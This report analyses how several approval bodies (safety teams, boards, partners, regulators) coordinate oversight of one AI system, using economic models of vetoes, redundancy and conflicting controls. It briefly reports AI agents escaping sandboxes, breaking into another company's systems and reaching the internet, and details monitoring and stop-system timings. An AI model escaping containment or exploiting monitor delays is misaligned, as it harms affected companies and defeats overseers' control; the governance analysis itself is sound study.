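# Coordination among separate approval bodies overseeing one AI system

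## What approval bodies are and what each can change in an AI system

An approval body is a group or agency whose consent a developer needs before it trains, releases or uses an AI system, or which can restrict the system afterwards. Several bodies usually oversee a large AI model at once. Within the company, these may include a safety review group, a product team and the board of directors. They may also include a commercial partner that hosts or sells the model, and the governments of the places where people use it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

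Economists use the term common agency for cases where several principals, each with its own aims, try to influence one agent. Here the agent is the AI system together with the company that runs it. Even when every principal is sensible, they may make conflicting demands on the agent, each leave the checking to the others, or all carry out the same check.

### The basic terms

An approval body is a group with the power to refuse, whose refusal is binding. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lacks this power, although it tests the most capable models. According to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It contributes expertise, which a developer can ignore. Many advisory committees also lack the power to refuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with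 dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership is the approval body because it can approve or reject the recommendation.

A lever is a way for an approval body to change what an AI system does or who can use it, such as by restricting a model to a list of trusted users.

A veto lets one body stop a release whatever the other bodies decide. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) describes a board committee that can delay a major release for as long as safety concerns remain. This open-ended delay works as a veto, provided that the committee itself judges when the concerns have been resolved. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would give public authorities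 a veto as well, letting them block models that pose unacceptable risks.

An override is the power to reverse another body's decision. When OpenAI set out its safety plan in December 2023, ETV Bharat quoted the company's statement that leadership was the decision-maker while the board "holds the right to reverse decisions". That wording would let the board reverse a decision not to release as well as a decision to release, whereas a veto can only stop an action.

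The default outcome is what happens to the system if the bodies reach no decision. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the default is to pause. When the company's monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the default were to continue, anyone who wanted the model to keep running could get their way by prolonging the discussion.

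### From training to public use

Different approval bodies have access to a model at different times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time) into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The main power at this stage is to stop the work or refuse to start it. For example, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

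Formal approval has also been moving earlier, from release into training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company described that standard as an aspiration. By November, every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent had to link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

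During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. The risk rises at this stage because, according to ITHome's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI staff can give the model wider internet access and access to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. External deployment follows, when outsiders get the model and commercial partners and governments gain most of their ways to influence it.

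| Stage | Lever | Usual holder | How quickly it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stopping a training run | Developer's leadership, security and research teams | Seconds to minutes after the decision | Blocks |
| Training, or between versions | Retraining | Developer's research teams | Days for a small adjustment, months for a new model | Alters the model |
| Internal and public use | Safety filters | Developer's safety team, sometimes a hosting partner | At once on each request; days or weeks to build or retune | Blocks |
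| Internal and public use | Standing instructions given to the model | Developer's product team, and businesses that build on the model | Minutes | Alters behaviour but not the trained model |
| Internal and public use | Access lists | Product or security team | Minutes to hours | Blocks |
| Release | Staged release to successively larger groups | Deployment team and leadership | Weeks to months | Blocks for a time |
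| After release | Withdrawal | Developer or hosting partner | Minutes to hours on their own servers; no effect on downloaded copies | Blocks |
| After release | Fines | Regulators and courts | Months to years | Puts pressure on the developer |
| Before or after release | Export licences | National trade authorities | From the day a rule takes effect; weeks or months per application | Blocks for some countries or customers |
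| Before or after release | Purchasing bans | Government departments and other large buyers | Days for new contracts, months for existing ones | Blocks for one buyer |

Most of these speeds are rough estimates based on how each lever works, but OpenAI gives a figure for the fastest. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also stops by default if Control Room itself goes down.

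Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but it is counted only from the decision. Under the targets OpenAI gave in August, an alert could take 30 minutes to go out after the monitoring software flagged something worrying, and the teams then had another 30 minutes to clear it. A doubtful case could therefore run for about an hour before the default pause took effect. A stop can last for days. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as ITHome reported.

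### Levers that block and levers that alter

The last column of the table matters because it separates measures that change the model from those that block requests. A safety filter blocks some requests without changing the model. Retraining changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts protective measures into several groups. Two of these, capability limitation (preventing the model from acquiring some dangerous skill) and behavioural alignment (training it to refuse), change the model. Two others, detection and intervention, and access control, mostly work by blocking.

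Standing instructions are text that a developer or customer places before every conversation, for instance to keep a banking assistant on the subject of banking. They change how the model behaves, but anyone with permission can delete them in a minute and restore the old behaviour.

Several approval bodies can each block requests without interfering with one another. If three bodies each run a filter, a request gets through only when all three allow it, and no filter changes how the others work. But when one body alters the model itself, it can affect what another has approved. Suppose a review group tests and approves a model, and a product team then retrains it to be more helpful with medical questions. The group's approval now applies to a version that nobody is using, and the refusals it relied on may have changed. The product team has undone the group's decision without having the power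 to override it, and perhaps without noticing.

Blocks such as filters and access lists work only where the approval body controls access to the model. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without them. Trained refusals remain in the copy, although further training can erode them.

Fines don't fit in either category. A regulator that fines a developer gives it a reason to make a change but doesn't alter the model directly, and the developer chooses which change to make.

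### Why divide authority at all

It would be simpler to give every lever to one group. There are decent reasons not to, and each has a price.

One reason to have separate approval bodies is that they need different expertise. The person who can tell whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon rarely knows how customers will react to a slow release. In 2025, OpenAI described a similar division of labour, in which one team forecasts dangerous capabilities, others research how to make models safe and reliable, and others write the usage policies, monitor the model in public use and act against abuse. The drawback is that what this last group learns does little good until it reaches a team that can retrain the model. Specialists also tend to judge by their own criteria, which can leave nobody responsible for weighing all the considerations together.

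Independence is another reason, since a team that gains from a release is a poor judge of whether it is safe. California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, but a company can't dispel that kind of suspicion by reviewing itself. In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

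Outside assessors are independent but see less than insiders do. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow access. Only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, she said, and none could read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them. Assessors are also limited in what they can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose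 that OpenAI declined to attest, so readers could learn that something is missing without learning what it is. The assessors' task is to report, so they become approval bodies only if somebody makes their findings binding.

The remaining reason is a second chance to catch errors. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring software. The software raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That result somewhat overstates how well the software works, since OpenAI built the safeguards after it knew what had happened. The September escape is better evidence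 because the monitors caught it live. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

These are layers of software within one company, so applying the comparison to several committees requires a further inference. A committee might get careless if another one is checking after it, but a monitoring program won't. Both kinds of oversight can add expense and delay, however. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and it reported "great cost and delays" to research from its new security requirements. It also accepts that the added requirements slow its releases.

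### Two teams and one model

For example, a company might have a finished model and two teams that each control one setting. The deployment team decides whether the model is available to a few vetted firms, to paying subscribers or to everyone. The safety team decides whether the model refuses only plainly dangerous requests or anything that comes near them. The deployment team mostly wants people to get use out of the model, and the safety team mostly wants to prevent harm, though each also cares about the other's goal. Neither team has a veto or an override.

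Narrow access and strict refusals are partial substitutes, since either one reduces misuse. Each team's best setting therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If the safety team expects a wide release, it tightens refusals. The deployment team then concludes that the model is safe enough for more users and widens access, so the safety team tightens refusals again. They may well end up with a model that anyone can use but that won't tell a nurse the maximum dose of a common painkiller, even though both teams would have preferred somewhat fewer users and a more useful model.

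The approval bodies settle at an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single body gains by changing only its own choice. The joint optimum is the set of choices that minimises the bodies' combined losses, given stated weights for each body's concerns. The equilibrium can differ from the joint optimum even when the bodies are competent and honest.

This report does not cover the case where a single team can make both kinds of change. That team would still face the hard judgement of trading usefulness against harm, but there would be no second decision-maker whose response anyone needs to predict. The report also excludes cases where several AI systems deal with one another, because the coordination needed there is between the systems rather than the people who approve them.

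## How many bodies must agree, and what that does to errors and delay

Two approval bodies can agree on what makes a model dangerous and still let a dangerous one through, because each makes mistakes. How often that happens depends partly on whether the company requires every body to approve a release or accepts the approval of any one of them. Requiring every body's approval catches more dangerous models but also delays more harmless ones.

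### All must approve, or one is enough

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme ways of arranging judges who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it. In a polyarchy, any one judge can approve it, so a project that one judge rejects may still be accepted by the next. The two arrangements produce different results even when the judges are equally able.

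Suppose that each of two bodies catches 80% of unsafe releases and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve a release, 4% of unsafe releases (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of safe ones (0.9 × 0.9) pass. If either approval is enough, a release is blocked only when both bodies refuse it. They both refuse 64% of unsafe releases (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of safe ones (0.1 × 0.1), so 36% of unsafe releases and 99% of safe ones pass.

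| Rule | Unsafe releases that pass | Safe releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 90% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 81% |
| Either of two is enough | 36% | 99% |
| All of three must approve | 0.8% | 73% |
| Any two of three must approve | 10% | 97% |

The best rule depends on how common unsafe releases are and how much harm they do. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed releases are unsafe, and a single body lets 10 of those through. Requiring a second approval cuts that to two, but it also blocks about 86 more of the 950 safe releases. The second approval is therefore worth having if one unsafe release does more harm than about 11 wrongly blocked ones. That threshold rises to 48 for a third approval and over 200 for a fourth. Blocking 48 safe releases to stop one unsafe one may be justified when a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, but not when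 the release is a new voice for a banking assistant. This is a reason to vary the number of approvals with the harm at stake.

*Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) later added committees to the comparison. It worked out the best size for each kind of organisation and the best level of consensus within a committee, taking into account the cost of reviews. In the last row of the table, any two of three committee members can approve a release. This committee lets through about half as many unsafe releases as a single body would, and also blocks fewer safe ones. However, it needs three reviews and three members who are open to persuasion. If one member refuses everything, the other two must both agree, and the figures go back to 4% and 81%.

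The calculation also covers only one attempt per release, but a developer can try again. If the developer resubmits an unsafe model unchanged and two bodies judge it afresh each time, the chance that both approve it on the same attempt rises from 4% to about 8% after two attempts and to roughly a third after ten. Bodies that keep records of their refusals can avoid this.

### Redundancy, and why the second check may be worth less

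Requiring two approvals for one decision is a form of redundancy, which can make a system more reliable even though it looks wasteful. The political scientist Martin Landau wrote the classic defence of redundancy in his 1969 essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with a flight that had a rudder problem, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

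Landau thought that government should learn from machines that use spare parts to stay reliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, traces his argument to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Adding spare parts usually costs far less than perfecting every part. Administrators tend to remove duplication instead. Under Robert McNamara, for example, Pentagon planners looked for duplicate weapons projects to eliminate, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters. Landau objected that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

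Landau's aircraft analogy, though, can support either approval rule, depending on which failure the company fears more. A spare engine helps because the plane can fly with only some of its engines working. Requiring every approval provides a similar backup for catching dangerous models, since one alert body can stop the release, while accepting any single approval provides a backup for getting useful models to the public.

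A second body also helps much less if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose that in half of all cases the two bodies rely on the same test results and so reach the same verdict. In those cases the second review adds nothing, and 20% of unsafe releases pass. In the other half the errors are independent and 4% pass. The average is 12%, three times the rate when errors are always independent. A third body that reads the same results lowers the average only to 10.4%. Adding more such bodies can never bring it below 10%, and each one blocks more safe releases. The money for a third body would be better spent on a different set of tests. This is a serious concern for AI because the developer often produces the evidence that everyone else reads, and outside assessors may have little access to anything more.

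So far each body has worked as hard with a colleague as it would alone. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, questioned that assumption in a different setting. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards around its nuclear sites, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. He described three mechanisms:

- Common-mode error: one cause defeats several protections at once, as when a guard is secretly working for the attackers.
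- Social shirking: each guard relies on the others and makes less effort.
- Overcompensation: people feel better protected and take bigger risks.

Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second approval body. If each body relies on the other and its detection rate falls from 80% to 55%, an unsafe release gets past each with probability 0.45, and past both with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, the same as with one careful body. The company now pays for two reviews, and if each body still wrongly blocks 10% of safe releases, the pair blocks 19%. If the bodies also share test results, as in the earlier example, about 33% of unsafe releases pass, compared with 20% for one careful body.

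The second body has an understandable reason to relax. In the example of 1,000 releases, the first body forwards 865, of which only 10 are unsafe. The second body's reviewers will see week after week that almost every file is fine, and their attention is very likely to slip at times.

Nobody has measured whether it would slip as far as 55% for AI approval bodies, and the evidence on guards isn't much better. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much Sagan's result depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and every added guard lowers the effectiveness of each by 15 percentage points. Two guards together then do best, at 84%, while five do worse than one, and six are useless. Bunn instead assumed that each added guard cuts every guard's effectiveness to 85% of its previous level. The force then reaches about 92% with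 five guards and declines only slowly after that. If each guard keeps 95% instead, the force soon approaches 100% and stays there across the range Bunn plotted.

Bunn thought multiplication more plausible than subtraction, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards are useless. That's weak evidence because, as Sagan had already pointed out, leaders need to be seen doing something after a disaster, and hiring guards is very visible. Bunn's better point is that there were no public data on the true curve. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But the simulation took those hypotheses as its starting point, so it isn't evidence of how hard real guards work.

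Extra people can also make each other more effective. Bunn cites guards at American nuclear plants who said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and he expects a stronger force to be more likely to stand and fight. Similarly, a safety reviewer who objects to a launch that everyone else in the company wants may hold out longer if a second approval body backs them.

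Bunn suggested running exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, and comparing the results for guard forces of different sizes. A company could test its approval bodies in a similar way, by slipping models with known flaws into the queue and recording which body catches which flaw, both when each works alone and when each knows that another will check. The results would show which blind spots the bodies share and whether each body makes less effort when it expects another check.

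Even diligent overseers may put in less effort when they can rely on each other's findings. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislative overseers of one agency, where checking is costly and whatever one overseer learns reaches the rest. Suppose an audit costs 6 and its findings are worth 4 to each of two overseers. The audit is worth doing because their combined benefit is 8, but neither will pay 6 for a benefit of 4, and each would rather wait for the other's report.

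*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) takes up Landau's question with a model in which agencies have their own aims and choose how hard to work. A superior decides how many agencies should handle a task. Duplication can help if the agencies' aims differ from the superior's. It helps less if even one agency has similar aims, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. The superior may not need duplication if it can take the job away from an agency that performs badly. For a company's board, this suggests that a second safety group is most useful when the board doesn't trust the first. If the board has one group that it trusts and can replace, it might do better to leave that group in sole charge.

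Landau's aircraft has no such problem. An engine doesn't ease off because there are three others on the wing.

### What several vetoes leave possible

Approval bodies also disagree about what they want, and then even perfect judgement on all sides won't produce a decision. Tsebelis (1995) studied this problem in national governments in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defining a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argued that the scope for change shrinks as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members within each become more united.

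As an example, access to a model can be scored from 0, where nobody can use it, to 10, where everyone can. Access is now at 2, where only a handful of vetted firms can use the model, and it stays there unless all the bodies agree to change it. Each body accepts any level closer to its own ideal than 2 is.

| Body | Ideal level | Levels it accepts in place of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | 4 | Above 2 and up to 6 |
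| Product team | 8 | Anything above 2 |
| Board | 6 | Anything above 2 |
| Hosting partner | 3 | Above 2 and up to 4 |
| Regulator | 1 | Below 2 |

If only the safety and product teams have vetoes, they can agree on anything up to 6. Giving the board a veto as well makes no difference, because its ideal lies between theirs and it accepts everything they both accept. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) calls such a player "absorbed". Adding a veto for the hosting partner lowers the limit to 4. If the regulator has a veto too, nothing can change, because it wants less access than there is now and everyone else wants more. The number of vetoes is therefore a poor guide to how hard change will be, since several bodies with similar aims may leave as much room for agreement as one, and a single outlier can block every change.

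Within the range that remains, the body that writes the proposal has the advantage. With just the safety and product teams, the product team can propose 6 as a final offer, and the safety team has no reason to prefer staying at 2. If the safety team writes the proposal, it can propose 4, its ideal, and the product team will accept because 4 is better than 2. Which team drafts the release plan therefore changes the result by two points, even though the vetoes are the same in both cases.

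Politics provides some evidence for the theory. Tsebelis points to the European Union, where national governments used to decide by unanimity, so each held a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. One case can't separate the effect of the voting rule from that of the governments' growing wish for a single market, but Tsebelis also reports that, more broadly, political systems with more veto players tend to pass fewer significant laws. Companies may be less prone to deadlock than parliaments, because a chief executive can usually dissolve or overrule an internal committee, while a prime minister can't remove a coalition partner and keep its votes. Governments and commercial partners are more like coalition partners, since the developer can't simply remove them.

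### Why conditions pile up

A body with a veto can refuse a release outright, or approve it on condition that the developer runs another test, drops a feature or waits for a report. Even if each condition is reasonable by itself, the total may be excessive.

*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) gives a simple model of why this happens. Drivers want to park in an empty lot beside a village. The lot gets less pleasant as it fills up, and there is plenty of parking a mile away. Two people each have the right to keep everyone out. One sells green permits and the other sells red ones, and a driver needs both.

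Suppose a parking space is worth 12 minus the number of cars in the lot. If parking is free, 12 cars come and crowding destroys the whole benefit. A single owner does best by charging 6, which brings in 6 cars and an income of 36. If drivers instead need permits from two people who each charge 3, the total price is still 6 and each permit holder earns 18. But either one can earn 20 by raising their charge to 4, which drives away one car and cuts the other's income to 15. The gain of 2 is smaller than the loss of 3, but the person who gains doesn't bear the loss. Both have the same incentive, so in equilibrium each charges 4, only 4 cars come and their combined income is 32. With three permit holders, each charges 3, 3 cars come and the combined income is 27.

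In general, when *n* people each hold a veto and set their charges independently, use falls to 1/(*n* + 1) of what it would be with free access. Use falls to 1/2 with one holder, 1/3 with two and 1/4 with three, and approaches zero as more are added. Each holder lowers their own charge when another raises theirs, but only by half as much, so the total still rises.

When a privacy authority asks for a month of extra work as a condition of approval, it counts the gain to privacy, while the safety team, the customers and the developer bear most of the delay. The same can happen with permits. Buchanan came across a businessman in Sardinia who wanted to build a resort but needed permits from several agencies, including the tourist board and the wildlife protection agency, any of which could stop the project. Multi-site medical research met a similar problem when each hospital's ethics committee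 could ask for its own changes to the same study.

The resemblance has limits, and Buchanan and Yoon admit some of them. Officials don't usually profit from the conditions they set, so they lack the permit seller's motive to charge more. They may also need a valid reason to refuse. But an unnecessary test wastes staff and time, whereas a permit fee only transfers money. And an official who cares about only one risk may reject any compromise, while a permit seller will accept a good enough offer.

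The fractions from the car park model don't carry over to AI. Half is the best level of use in the car park because cars crowd each other out, and the single owner happens to choose that level. The best level could be close to full use for a safe AI model with enough computing power, or zero for a dangerous one, in which case it is right for the accumulated conditions to prevent release. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) goes further and argues that the car park model is wrong even on standard economic assumptions, and that its remedy of a single owner is misleading where the resource is knowledge.

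Conditions can also overlap or conflict, which prices can't. One test report may satisfy two bodies, so that the second condition requires nothing extra. Or two conditions may contradict each other, so that the developer can't meet both however much it pays, as when one authority wants it to keep user conversations for investigators and another wants it to delete them for privacy.

There is little evidence on how much burden overlapping agencies impose in practice. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, studied public-private partnerships in China and found that greater redundancy among agencies was associated with a heavier burden on contractors, though the relationship was not linear. A full comparison would also need to include the bad projects that the extra agencies stopped.

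Much of the delay comes from repeating reviews, because retraining the system at one body's request can void another's approval. Suppose all the bodies review a version at the same time, and each has a 30% chance of requesting a change that sends the new version back to everyone. With one body, the developer can expect about 1.4 rounds of review. With two bodies, it's about 2 rounds, with three almost 3, and with five about 6. The bodies would probably request fewer changes in later rounds, so these figures are on the high side. Reviewing one after another would take longer still, because the review times add up, whereas a parallel round takes only as long as the slowest review.

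### The default outcome

While the bodies argue, the default outcome stays in force. In the earlier example, the default was access at 2, and the safety and product teams settled between 4 and 6, depending on which team wrote the proposal. Now suppose the default is 10, so everyone can use the model unless both teams agree to restrict it. The product team, whose ideal is 8, will accept nothing below 6. The safety team, whose ideal is 4, will accept any restriction because 10 is so far from its ideal. They settle at 8 if the product team writes the proposal and at 6 if the safety team does. The teams have the same preferences and power as before, but access is two points higher whichever team writes the proposal.

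The change hurts the regulator even more. When the default was 2, its veto alone could stop any expansion. With a default of 10, refusing every proposal only keeps the model open to all, the opposite of what the regulator wants.

Delay also favours the body that prefers the default. With access at 2, each week of talks is worse for the product team, whose ideal is six points away, than for the safety team, whose ideal is only two points away. The safety team therefore has less to lose by asking for another study. With access at 10, the distances are reversed, and the product team has less to lose by waiting. Time limits and tie-breaking rules reduce this advantage, but they also need a default for when time runs out.

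Absence can have the same effect as a vote for the default. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Parliament, which needs a majority of all its members, not just those present, to pass some amendments. If a third of them are absent, an amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of those present. A review board with a similar rule can block a release because two members are absent.

Blocking by default is often sensible for a first release, but blocking an update usually leaves people using the old version. If the update fixes a dangerous flaw, holding it back prolongs the danger. If three bodies must all approve, and each independently blocks 10% of safe releases by mistake, they will hold up 27% of good repairs.

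The default often changes at release as well. Before release, a model normally stays inside the company until the bodies approve it, so delay favors whoever is most worried about harm. Afterwards, it normally stays available until somebody decides to restrict it. OpenAI's default pause after a security alarm is an exception, but it doesn't cover ordinary disagreements about a product. A safety team that wants to withdraw a released model may need the agreement of the same people it could have kept waiting before release. Those people can ask for another study, and customers will keep using the model until the study is finished.

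## When safety and deployment teams set their controls against each other

The deployment and safety teams from the earlier example can push access and refusals further than either team wants, even though neither holds a veto. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this happens.

### Two teams, two settings

The deployment team sets the breadth of access, *x*, where 0 means nobody outside the company can use the system. The safety team sets the strictness of refusal, *y*, where 0 means the system refuses only plainly dangerous requests. Neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. Net availability, *N* = *x* − *y*, represents how much of the system's help reaches the public.

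The deployment team would like *N* to be 10 and the safety team would like it to be 4. Each team also pays for using its own lever. Wider access takes computing power, customer support and staff to deal with abuse. Stricter refusals take engineering work and bring complaints from people the system has turned away. Each team tries to make its own loss as small as possible:

- Deployment team's loss: (*N* − 10)² + 0.5*x*²
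- Safety team's loss: (*N* − 4)² + 0.5*y*²

Because of the squares, a miss of 4 points hurts four times as much as a miss of 2.

If the deployment team takes *y* as given, its loss changes with *x* at the rate 2(*x* − *y* − 10) + *x*. The loss is lowest where that rate is zero, at *x* = (20 + 2*y*)/3. The same calculation for the safety team gives *y* = (2*x* − 8)/3, or 0 if *x* is 4 or less. So when one team moves its control by one point, the other moves its own by two-thirds of a point.

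If the safety team starts with *y* at 0, the deployment team sets *x* at 6.67. The safety team finds that too much and raises *y* to 1.78. The deployment team then widens access to 7.85, and the safety team tightens refusals to 2.57. The adjustments keep shrinking, and the settings converge to *x* = 8.8 and *y* = 3.2, the only pair of values that satisfies both formulas. This is the equilibrium, since neither team can reduce its loss by changing its own setting alone. Net availability is 5.6, the deployment team's loss is 58.08 and the safety team's is 7.68.

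If both teams cut their settings by 3.2, to *x* = 5.6 and *y* = 0, net availability is still 5.6, so neither team is further from its goal. But the deployment team's loss falls to 35.04 and the safety team's to 2.56, because the losses no longer include the burden of 3.2 points of access and 3.2 points of refusal that cancelled each other out. With equal weight on the two losses, this pair is also the joint optimum, with a combined loss of 37.6 compared with 65.76 at the equilibrium.

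The teams may not stay there. With refusals at 0, the deployment team could cut its loss to 33.33 by widening access to 6.67. With access at 5.6, the safety team could cut its loss to 0.85 by raising *y* to about 1.07. Each team has a reason to make the first small move back towards the equilibrium, so a bargain would need something to keep both teams to it.

### Why cheaper levers make things worse

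In this model, the teams do much worse when their controls are easier to use. With 0.1 in place of 0.5 in both formulas, access rises to about 33.3 and strictness to about 26.7.

| | Cost factor 0.5 | Cost factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access, *x* | 8.8 | 33.3 |
| Strictness, *y* | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| Net availability, *N* | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Deployment team's loss | 58.1 | 122.2 |
| Safety team's loss | 7.7 | 78.2 |
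| Combined loss at the joint optimum | 37.6 | 22.7 |

Each team undoes more of the other's move when its own control is easier to adjust. It offsets about 0.91 of a point for every point, up from 0.67. The contest then lasts much longer, and the total burden rises even though each step takes less effort. At the joint optimum, easier adjustment does help, as the last row shows. Giving both teams faster tools for changing their settings may therefore backfire unless the company also changes how they decide. Penalties from regulators would have the opposite effect by making wide access more expensive, though they cause other difficulties when several regulators set them.

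In the extreme case, using a lever carries no penalty. If this is true only for the safety team, it can always bring *N* back to exactly 4. The deployment team, taking refusals as given, raises access to 12, and the safety team cancels the excess with *y* = 8. The deployment team bears the penalty for that access but has no influence on the result. If neither team faces a penalty, no equilibrium exists, because *N* can't be 4 and 10 at once and neither team has any reason to stop adjusting its lever.

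*The theory of economic policy* (Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett, 2011) proves both results in general form for governments, central banks and other economic players. If only one player has enough separate levers to hit all its targets, the others' efforts on a shared target are ineffective. If two players both have that much control and want different values for a shared target, there is no equilibrium. An earlier paper, *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets* (Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett, 2005), shows the same for players who adjust their levers repeatedly. Repetition therefore doesn't remove the conflict unless the players come to share the same target values.

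### What the model leaves out

Adding the two losses assumes, without mathematical justification, that a point of loss to one team matters as much as a point to the other. If the safety team's loss counts five times as much, the joint optimum moves from *x* = 5.6 to about 4.6, and *y* stays at 0. Depending on the weights, the optimal *x* can lie anywhere between 4 and 6.67. Somebody with authority over both teams has to choose the weights, and a team that knows this has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

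Some safety requirements should be fixed limits rather than terms in the sum. If availability above 5 would let somebody build a biological weapon, no gain in usefulness makes 5.6 acceptable. The company should cap availability at 5 and minimize the combined loss within that limit, which here gives *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. The smooth curve in the safety team's formula suits harms that grow gradually, such as bad advice or spam, but is a poor fit for a catastrophe.

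The formula *N* = *x* − *y* is also a drastic simplification. Narrow access keeps some people out altogether, while strict refusals let everyone in but block certain topics, so two systems with the same *N* could serve very different people. In the model, every point of refusal is waste because narrower access achieves the same thing with less effort. But a real filter that stops requests about nerve agents and little else may do something that no access list can, so the finding that *y* should be 0 deserves little trust. The finding that two teams can put a lot of effort into cancelling each other's work is more believable.

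Not every disagreement leads the teams to set their controls against each other. The deployment team stops at 6.67 on its own because access is costly, so a safety team that wanted *N* to be 7 would leave refusals at 0.

The model also assumes that the teams agree about the facts and differ only in what they want. In a real company, they may also disagree about how dangerous the system is. Blinder, in *Issues in the Coordination of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, argued that a lack of coordination can look quite different depending on its cause. If the teams disagree about facts, shared tests might settle the dispute, but a compromise between two wrong estimates might not help anyone. The economist Jeffrey Frankel studied a similar case, giving economic policymakers the same aims but different theories of the economy, drawn at random from eleven. Cooperation improved the outcome in about two-thirds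 of cases and made no difference or did harm in the rest.

### The same contest between central banks and governments

Economists described this kind of contest long before AI companies had safety teams. In many countries, an independent central bank sets interest rates while the government decides how much to tax and spend. Lower interest rates and larger deficits both raise total demand, which reduces unemployment for a while but pushes up prices. In *Policy Games*, Nordhaus (1994) worked out what happens when the central bank and the government make these choices separately.

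In Nordhaus's model, the central bank cares most about inflation, so it wants less demand and more government saving. The government wants more demand because voters dislike unemployment, and it likes running deficits because spending and tax cuts are popular. It borrows more to create jobs, and the bank raises interest rates to hold prices down. In equilibrium, the deficit and interest rates are both higher than either side wants. Demand settles at the level the bank prefers, so the extra borrowing doesn't create the jobs the government wanted. The bank doesn't mind high interest rates in themselves, so it is like the safety team that loses nothing by using its control.

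Blinder (1982) had already complained of a mix of policies that moved demand "sideways" while interest rates stayed "sky high". Nordhaus's clearest example was the Reagan administration's tax and spending policy. It raised the underlying US deficit to about 3% of national income in 1984–86, and real interest rates (rates minus inflation) were 2 to 4 percentage points higher than in earlier periods. He saw the same pattern in Germany after unification, when the government declined to raise taxes to pay for it and the central bank responded to the surge in demand by raising interest rates sharply.

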